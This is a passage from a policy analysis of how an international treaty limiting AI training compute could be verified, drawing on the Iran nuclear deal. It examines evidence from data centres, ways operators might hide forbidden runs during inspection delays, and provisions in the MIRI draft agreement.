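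Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) argued that Section T already worked this way, because any unapproved use of the listed technologies was a breach and nobody would have to prove Iran's intentions. This is mostly right about the cameras, but the ban covers only equipment "suitable" for a nuclear device, and Iran could dispute whether a particular camera was suitable. Brookings conceded that inspections would have to start from evidence found elsewhere, usually by intelligence agencies.

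Declarations would be much less useful for simulation, because Iran could not declare a permitted amount of something banned outright. A list of everyone in Iran who used a neutron code would mostly name reactor engineers and students. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Gorwitz and colleagues write that Section T "was never implemented in any serious way", and that some of its designers did not believe anyone could verify it.

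## What evidence an AI facility leaves behind

Computer simulation was the hardest to find of all the weapons work that the Iran deal banned, because someone could delete the files in minutes. Some researchers now propose treaties to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly everything such a treaty banned would be computation, so inspectors would face the same difficulty at almost every site.

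### What a treaty would forbid

AI developers train their largest models on thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. The chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Most proposed limits refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

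Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying agreements on AI, four of which name a threshold. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. Three of the four also call for licensing or monitoring computing clusters above a certain size, in one case 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. (The H100 dates from 2022 and is the usual yardstick, so researchers count newer chips as so many "H100-equivalents".)

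*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) deals with two kinds of violation, unauthorized training and unauthorized data centres. An unregistered cluster is a violation whatever it was running. At a registered site, inspectors need to know what the chips have been computing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that a beneficial training run and one meant to help criminals would look much the same to an observer, because both would use identical hardware and might differ only in their code and data.

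Evidence of past computing could come from several places. The times in this table are rough estimates for a large site.

| Evidence | Time needed to remove it | Who controls it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, grid connection, cooling | Months or years | The operator, though satellites can photograph it | That a large computing site exists, and roughly its capacity |
| Chips | Hours to unplug, days or weeks to move | The operator | How much computing was possible |
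| Suppliers' and utilities' records, staff's knowledge | The operator cannot remove it alone | Other companies and individual people | Purchases, power use and sometimes the purpose |
| Logs, checkpoints, model weights | Seconds to hours | The operator | What the chips computed |

Apart from what staff know, the evidence that lasts longest reveals least about what the chips computed.

### Buildings, cooling and electricity

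Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds large AI sites in satellite pictures. The group looks for cooling units around the buildings or on their roofs, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The group can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

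Demolishing a building would not remove the evidence in older pictures of the site. Epoch AI uses such pictures to work out when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Thermal pictures from drones can help show when a site is running.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and expects to miss many data centres below 100 MW. A data centre built to Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI also often cannot tell which company is renting a site. A government agency with its own satellites and informants should be better at finding sites, but overhead images would not help it much in determining what they are used for.

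Satellites are also much less useful for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognized every data centre above 10 MW in its test images and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and a site that size has a cooling plant that is unusually large for such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

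Electricity records can show activity from before an inspection, because a utility keeps them whatever the operator does. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which most commercial buildings do not. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 MW. A site with its own generators would not appear in a utility's records.

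### The chips and the people who know about them

An operator could empty a site much faster than it could demolish it. Ten thousand H100s come in about 1,250 servers of roughly 130 kg each. Together the servers weigh about 160 tonnes and would fill around ten lorries. Staff can slide them out of their racks, but disconnecting and packing so many would take a lot of work.

The operator could not easily remove the evidence that it once had the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000. But if a treaty included a register of chips,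 inspectors could ask for a particular chip by its serial number, and the operator would have to explain any empty rack.

The people who worked on a project are the best evidence of its purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that developers had named for several models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A forbidden project of that size would have many possible whistleblowers, and inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers.

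Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because a government could use a small, carefully vetted team. AI systems that write code and run experiments also reduce the number of people a project needs. A government that wanted to cheat might control the electricity company and could threaten its own citizens, but it would have less influence over a foreign chip supplier.

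### Logs, checkpoints and model weights

The best evidence of what a cluster computed is digital. Logs record which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that developers save during training so they can resume after a failure. A series of checkpoints, with the code and data, would let inspectors reconstruct a training run in detail.

The operator can erase all of this quickly. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the American standards agency NIST, defines sanitizing a storage device as making access to its data "infeasible for a given level of effort" (NIST, 2025). It includes guidelines on cryptographic erasure, which is common on encrypted devices. The device stores everything in encrypted form, and the operator destroys the key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so destroying it takes almost no time, however much data it protected.

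Destroying the encryption key works only if the device encrypted the data from the start and no copy of the key survives. It also doesn't remove forgotten backups, copies on staff laptops or files held by a cloud company. Still, an operator who follows the guidance can expect the erasure to succeed, while someone scrubbing a uranium workshop can't be confident of removing every particle. A blank disk might look suspicious, but companies also wipe disks for ordinary reasons, such as protecting customers' data.

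As with bomb simulations, an operator who destroyed every copy would also lose the result, but a single copy is enough to keep it and can be stored far from the chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a finger-sized drive or cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 80 seconds. Shavit warned that people could copy the weights of a forbidden model "undetectably" and run it on consumer hardware.

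### A uranium particle and a used chip

Uranium work inevitably leaves particles, and their isotopes show whether the uranium was enriched. Computation has no such by-product and mainly gives off heat. Chips work by switching electrical charges, and new results constantly overwrite old ones.

Suppose inspectors take two H100s from a registered facility, one that spent March training a forbidden model and another that was running a permitted one. Both chips lose the contents of their working memory once the operator cuts the power. There appears to be no published laboratory test that would then show which chip trained the forbidden model.

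The electricity records and dated satellite pictures that survive from an AI facility show when it was active and roughly how much power it used, but not what it computed. A uranium particle, by contrast, shows what the material was but usually not when it arrived, which is why Iran could blame old work or imported equipment.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards, and that AI has nothing equivalent. The paper is mainly concerned with predicting whether a system will do harm. Establishing that a training run took place is easier, but inspectors have no equivalent of a swipe sample for that either.

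### Wear and leftover memory

Chips age with use, and researchers have looked for information in the wear. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and Weng, 2023) reports the closest result to a physical trace of past computing. The researchers worked with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange, which cloud companies rent to one customer after another. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time changes slightly, and this slows signals by a measurable amount. By timing signals on a rented FPGA, the researchers recovered data that a previous user had loaded and deleted.

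The method works only if the attacker knows the layout of the earlier user's circuit and the secret value stays in one place long enough to leave a mark. AI training does not provide these conditions. The numbers passing through a chip's circuits change constantly, and the weights change at every training step, so any wear would reflect an average over all of them.

Wear can more plausibly show how long a device has been in use. When a device is switched on, each cell of its static memory settles at 0 or 1. In a new chip about half the cells settle each way, and use shifts the pattern. *Silicon Dating* (2020) uses this shift to tell second-hand chips from new ones. After aged devices had sat unpowered for six weeks, the method's accuracy fell by only about 7%, so an operator could not erase the signs of wear by leaving chips on a shelf for a few weeks. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on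 a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) estimates how long devices had been running in real deployments.

These studies covered small electronic devices, so somebody would have to repeat the work on data-centre chips. If the results held, inspectors could test a claim that chips had stayed in storage since delivery. The test would not help at a busy registered site, where every chip should show wear.

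Data left in a chip's memory is more informative but much shorter-lived. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes several attacks on graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. The attacks worked because the processors did not clear their memory between jobs, so a new program could read what the last one had left. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind that exposed parts of a language model's responses to another user of the same chip. Manufacturers have since fixed many of these flaws. Even on an unpatched chip, the next job may overwrite the data, and switching off the power erases it.

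### Testing where a model came from

Inspectors who can query a suspect model may be able to tell whether it was made from another model. Developers often make a new model by further training an existing one, which usually changes it only a little. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that relies on this. It gives two models many random prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. If they agree much more often than unrelated models do, one probably descends from the other.

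*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether someone trained a model independently of a known one. A language model tends to memorize text from late in its training best, so models derived from it should assign slightly higher probability to text that came later in the original's training. The test needs the original developer's training data, or at least the order of part of it, and is costly to run.

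The test in *Stemma* (2026) needs only written answers from the suspect model but much fuller access to the known one. It allows for ordinary changes to the suspect model, but assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to evade the test. A government hiding a treaty violation would probably try to do that.

Such tests could help if a state secretly built on another country's model or trained a registered one further than the treaty allowed. They would not show how much computing the extra training took or which facility did it. They also do not help with a model trained from scratch in secret, because there is no known parent model to compare it with.

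### Evidence that someone has to record at the time

AI facilities leave so little evidence by accident that most researchers on AI verification want to create it deliberately. Shavit's proposal is the most developed early example. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the weights held in the chip's memory and save the copy with a short digital fingerprint that the operator could not alter. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint, the operator would have to produce a training record that leads to those exact weights, and inspectors would check the record by re-running parts of the training.

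A fragment of weights would then serve as evidence much as a uranium particle does, because practically no other training run would produce the same fragment. Shavit calculated that an owner of 100,000 chips would have to submit about 770 of them a year for inspectors to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations. For a world stock of ten million faster chips, he estimated that 232 inspectors would be needed, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, and the number of checks needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

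The chips would need security features that many existing ones lack, and the operator would have years of private access to defeat them. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. They also describe adding separate devices that both sides have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a facility, so the operator can later show that its declared work matches them.

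A power meter is simpler. During training, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility's power supply and looked for this cycle in it. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not disguised, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

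Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the method, by varying the amount of work enormously from cycle to cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. These results come from a model of a data centre, not measurements at a real one, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

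The meter has to take at least two readings a second to capture the rhythm. An ordinary electricity meter records an average over many minutes, so the utility records that inspectors asked for would not show it.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that old records of total energy use are much weaker evidence. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use what it saves for hidden work. In measurements on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, one such schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of the chip's declared capacity. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

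If those percentages held for 10,000 H100s running for 100 days, the hidden work at 41% would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times a limit of 10²⁵. At 5.9% it would be about 5 × 10²⁴, or half the limit. Some of this work might be low-precision arithmetic that is less useful for training.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Access can replace a sensor while the forbidden job is running, but after the operator has erased the job, an inspector in the room has little to examine.

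Governments would also have to agree to all this before any suspicion arose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested that states were less likely to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing.

### Are large AI sites harder to hide than nuclear workshops?

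Defenders of AI verification can fairly reply to much of this that the largest AI sites are very hard to hide. Heinonen's bomb-parts workshop would occupy about 200 square metres. Albright's small enrichment plant, with 300 centrifuges, would need a few tens of kilowatts at most, even if its machines were several times less efficient than modern Western ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs hundreds of times that much power and gives off nearly all of it as heat.

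The supply chain for AI chips is also easier to watch than the one for uranium. Iran could mine its own uranium and build its own centrifuges, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody today could secretly build a factory for the most advanced AI chips. A cheating state would have to buy the chips or divert them from known stocks.

How far this helps depends on the limit in the treaty. Shavit credits an H100 with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives the following minimum times for reaching each limit:

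| Limit on training compute | 1,000 H100s (about 1 MW) | 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | 100,000 H100s (100 MW or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 4 months | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Real runs would probably take two or three times as long, because chips rarely work at full speed. To break a limit of 10²⁷, a state would need a site close to the largest column, which would be hard to miss. To break a limit of 10²⁴, it would need only 1,000 chips for about a month, in a building whose cooling might pass for a hospital's. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. They expect limits to fall because better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. Baker and colleagues add that developers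 are getting better at spreading training over several smaller sites.

Inspectors could miss even a large site if a state deliberately hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Satellites would probably not detect its heat. But the state would need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay power cables, and training at this scale needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary industrial site.

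Size therefore helps inspectors most with unregistered clusters, where finding the site is enough to prove a violation. It does not help at a registered site with 100,000 chips, because an operator there could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations in a few days and go back to permitted work. The building, the cooling and the number of chips would be unchanged, and the monthly electricity bill might hardly change.

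## What a 24-day delay would allow at an AI facility

A treaty could ban AI training runs above a fixed number of operations and copy the Iran deal's access procedure. An inspection agency that suspected a data centre of breaking the ban would ask for an explanation, then request access in writing, and might wait 24 days to get in. The operator could use that time to remove evidence, as critics expected Iran to do, or to finish the banned run.

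### From the first question to day 1

As in the Iran deal, the agency would begin by asking the operator about a specific location and explaining its concern. If the site were unregistered, the operator would learn that someone had found the building. At a registered site, the agency would have to explain why it doubted the declared work, which would reveal more. For example, if it mentioned power readings from March, the operator would know which records to change.

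The operator would want to save the model first. To resume training elsewhere, a developer needs a full checkpoint, which can be several times larger than the weights because it also holds running averages used to update them. Even a ten-terabyte checkpoint would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The operator could send it abroad before replying to the agency, and inspectors could not then retrieve it or seal it as they can seal uranium they find. With the training code and data, a team there could continue the run on other chips.

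By the end of day 1, the operator could also have stopped the job, destroyed the encryption keys to the logs and switched the chips to permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Relabelling past work would take more care. A cluster's job records are ordinary files, and by day 14 the operator could have written new ones that show one forbidden run as a dozen small permitted ones. The forged records would have to agree with whatever outsiders had recorded. It would be easy to match a monthly electricity total, but much harder to get several hundred employees to tell inspectors the same story.

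### Ten lorries by day 14

At an unregistered site the chips are the main evidence, so the operator would have to move them. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a recent system, holds 72 chips in one rack, according to Lenovo. Ten thousand chips would fill 139 racks. Each rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws about 120 kW, according to RDP's *GB300 NVL72*, so together they weigh about 190 tonnes and need about 17 MW. If a lorry carries 20 tonnes, it can take 14 racks, and ten lorries could move all 139.

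Loading the racks would probably take less time than disconnecting their power, network and liquid cooling. A crew that cleared ten racks a day would finish on day 14, and one that cleared six a day would finish on day 24. These rates are guesses, but neither seems demanding for a state in a hurry.

An American criminal case gives some idea of how fast chips can move. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that smugglers diverted at least $510 million worth of AI servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that is equivalent to some 16,000 H100s in a few weeks. The buyer was supposedly keeping the servers in storage, so the case is weak evidence of how long a crew needs to dismantle a working data centre.

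Prosecutors say the defendants also prepared for inspections by setting out thousands of non-working copies of the real servers and using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the charges, the same copies later fooled auditors from the US Commerce Department. An inspector who arrived on day 24 and compared stickers with a list might find nothing wrong.

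Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who shows them round, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. Testing is the best of these defences, because a dummy would need real chips to pass.

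The building, its substation and its cooling plant would remain after the hall was emptied, and foreign governments might see the lorries leaving. As at Turquzabad, though, inspectors could end up with good evidence that something had been there without knowing where it had gone.

### Time to finish the run

During a 24-day delay (2,073,600 seconds), 100,000 H100s could complete about 10²⁶ operations. This assumes each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its top speed and a reasonable guess for real training.

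| Time since the written request | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 × 10²² | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 days | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 days | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 89 days (UN sanctions return, in the Iran timetable) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total (Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)). The law requires developers of these models to write safety frameworks and report incidents, but it does not ban the models (the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

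A treaty could set a far lower limit, such as 10²⁴ operations. The 100,000 chips would pass that in about five and a half hours, so an operator could start the forbidden run after receiving the agency's first question and finish it the same day. Even 1,000 chips would reach the limit on day 23 of the delay.

A government enriching uranium during a dispute would have to stop early enough to remove the centrifuges and scrub the rooms, while an AI operator at a registered site could train until the last night of the delay and erase the logs in minutes. The state would still run some risk by continuing, since a foreign intelligence service might be listening or an employee might talk.

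The delay matters less under a high limit. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 230 days, so an operator could finish it in 24 days only if it was already about 90% complete.

### What the draft agreements provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. States would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and accept continuous monitoring there. If a "challenge inspection" were called at a suspect site, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. During those hours, foreign officials could watch the site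 and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

A 24-hour limit suits AI much better than a 24-day one. An operator starting from nothing would need about 23,000 H100s to pass 10²⁴ operations in a day, and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of finding a site that large beforehand. Scher and colleagues assume that training gets twice as much computation from each chip, which would halve the number of chips needed. They describe their figures as guesses for negotiators to revise.

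Inspectors searching vehicles would find a lorry full of racks but would not detect a file transfer. In an earlier paper, Scher and Thiergart noted that joint monitoring of a data centre's network traffic could make it harder to move model weights out, though they did not develop the idea. This monitoring would help at registered sites, where inspectors could install the equipment in advance.

The MIRI draft does not require a suspect site to keep its logs or suspend computing during the 24 hours. The agency can order a pause in a declared run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. States also promise not to deliberately hide things from each other's satellites and other remote intelligence-gathering. A lawyer might stretch that promise to cover erased logs, but a treaty that relies on logs should address their erasure explicitly.

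The 24 hours also do not start until the Executive Council calls for the inspection. The Council has no deadline for that decision and can make it only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Iran could not block one while the Western governments had five votes.

Scher and colleagues have two answers to this. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and a government with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions" by itself as a last resort, including sabotage or a military strike on the chips. As with snapback, a government might hesitate to carry out that threat over one doubtful building, and it would presumably hesitate even more if the building were in China or the United States.

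Other proposals are hard to compare on speed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, six challenge inspections and five tamper-proof cameras. They do not cover how quickly inspectors would gain access or what a state would have to preserve in the meantime, and they leave the handling of disputes to later work.

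*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, and Scher and colleagues also based their challenge inspections on it. Members of the convention have the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No government has ever used this right. It may deter violations anyway, but governments have no experience of carrying out such an inspection when a state resists.

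### Leaving the site unchanged

Section Q did not require Iran to leave a site unchanged while the parties argued about access. An AI treaty could impose that duty as soon as the state receives the agency's first question. The operator would have to keep every log and checkpoint, leave the chips where they were and stop the disputed job. Courts impose the same kind of duty when they order companies in a lawsuit to preserve their documents.

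The duty would make the clean-up itself a violation. Inspectors who found blank disks would no longer have to prove what had been on them. It would also give the state less reason to delay, since a state that obeyed it would lose 24 days of training.

Outsiders could not tell whether the operator was obeying, though, unless monitors were already at the site. A state willing to break the limit on training might also break this rule and claim that a disk had failed. That claim would be plausible for one disk but much less so for a whole cluster's records.

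Honest operators would also bear a cost. If the agency could not tell which job was the forbidden one, it might have to stop them all. At the same 2025 price, and assuming that chips last four years, idling 100,000 H100s for 24 days would waste about $50 million of chip time, before counting lost customers. Rival governments could also make requests to slow each other's companies. A workable rule would let permitted services continue and would compensate the operator when a suspicion turned out to be false. With those two conditions the duty seems worth having, because even if a state broke it, other governments would have a clearer violation to act on.

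### Starting the clock at the first question

Counting the 24 days from the agency's first question would eliminate the open-ended stage that critics of the Iran deal complained about, so a state would gain no time by answering slowly or in instalments.

The objection is that early questions often clear up honest misunderstandings. If each one started a countdown to a vote, the agency would ask fewer of them, and states would treat routine queries as accusations. The agency would also need its case ready before it asked anything.

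Scher and colleagues shorten the stage instead. A state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days is still enough for 100,000 chips to do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the draft's limit. Changing when the clock starts would therefore help only a little with AI unless the total time allowed is a matter of hours or the state has to stop the suspect job when the question arrives. It would help more with small clusters, since 1,000 chips need most of the 24 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

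### Records made before anyone asks

An operator gains little by erasing a log if someone else already has a copy. In the MIRI draft, states would give the agency a register of their clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. At each registered site the agency could use resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and could re-run declared work to check it. With this monitoring, inspectors would lose very little evidence during a 24-day dispute over access to a registered site, and they would probably have detected the forbidden run while it was going on.

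Registers also make inspections more useful. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there. American export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not what a building holds today. Most buyers do not have to keep an inventory log, but the US government requires one from the foreign data centres it has given a special trusted status.

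Avellar and Grunewald also describe a way to check a chip's location without entering the building. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 100 kilometres away. If the agency repeated the test every hour, it would notice on day 1 that a rack had stopped replying. The method can't track a chip that is switched off in a lorry or a warehouse, and an operator could blame a power cut, but the agency would still know when the replies stopped.

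All of this depends on the state having registered the site. A secret site would have no sealed logs or monitors, so inspectors would again have to rely on whatever evidence the operator had left. Permanent monitoring also costs more and is more intrusive than occasional inspections. But for registered sites it is the most valuable of the four changes, because it is the only one that works even if the state lies.

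### Removing chips as a breach in itself

Section Q did not make it a violation for Iran to empty a building before inspectors arrived, but an AI treaty could make any unapproved removal of chips a violation, whatever the chips had been used for. The MIRI draft requires a state to give 14 days' notice of every transfer and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the agency has certified their destruction, so an operator could not explain an empty rack by saying the chips had failed.

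This rule would be easy to apply because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips computed. It would also remove much of the advantage of a 24-day delay at a registered site, because the operator could no longer move the chips to a hidden building without breaking the treaty.

Chips fail and technicians replace them every week, so a strict rule would produce a steady stream of trivial violations that governments would learn to ignore. A small tolerance for replacements would deal with this. The draft also allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notice "as soon as practicable", and a state in a dispute would be tempted to declare an emergency. After any such transfer, the agency could insist on seeing the chips at their new address within a day.

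Newer chips make the size limit harder to apply. Under the draft's formula, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic, each chip in a GB300 rack counts as about 3.8 H100s. A tray of four is therefore about 15 H100-equivalents, just under the limit of 16. An operator could in principle scatter 10,000 chips as 2,500 trays, each small enough to need no registration. The draft forbids splitting clusters to escape the rules, but inspectors would have to find the trays to prove a violation. The formula also overrates chips that are fast at low-precision arithmetic, whose advantage in ordinary training is smaller.

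### The cost to secrecy

A swipe sample reveals little about an enrichment plant beyond the isotopes on it. Inspectors who could read everything on a data centre's disks would have the model itself and customers' private data. Company lawyers and defence ministries would resist this, and such resistance has succeeded before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. The paper also suggests that worries about Chinese espionage could keep China out of an international AI agency.

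Scher and colleagues try to limit what inspections would expose. Inspectors could not take storage devices away from a training site, and they would report only what bears on the treaty. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This concession is probably unavoidable, but a state that wanted to cheat would do so at those sites. Another clause requires the agency to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered, so a French or Indian company would have good reason to be wary of it.

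Short deadlines make the secrecy problem worse, because an honest firm would have only a day to separate what inspectors may see from what they may not. The solution may be to preserve the evidence on the first day and examine it later. Technicians from both sides could copy the chips' memory and the job logs onto encrypted drives, with the key split so that neither side could open them alone. The two sides could then argue about access for 24 days without losing much evidence.

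The amount of data to copy is manageable. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, so 139 racks would fill 2.8 petabytes, or roughly a hundred large drives. But the state would have to let the copying team in on day 1, and entry is most of what it would be refusing. It would also have to believe that the other side could not break the encryption later. A registered site could make such copies routinely under seal. At a secret site, the proposal would depend on the 24-hour right of entry in the MIRI draft, and on whether Washington and Beijing would vote for it.
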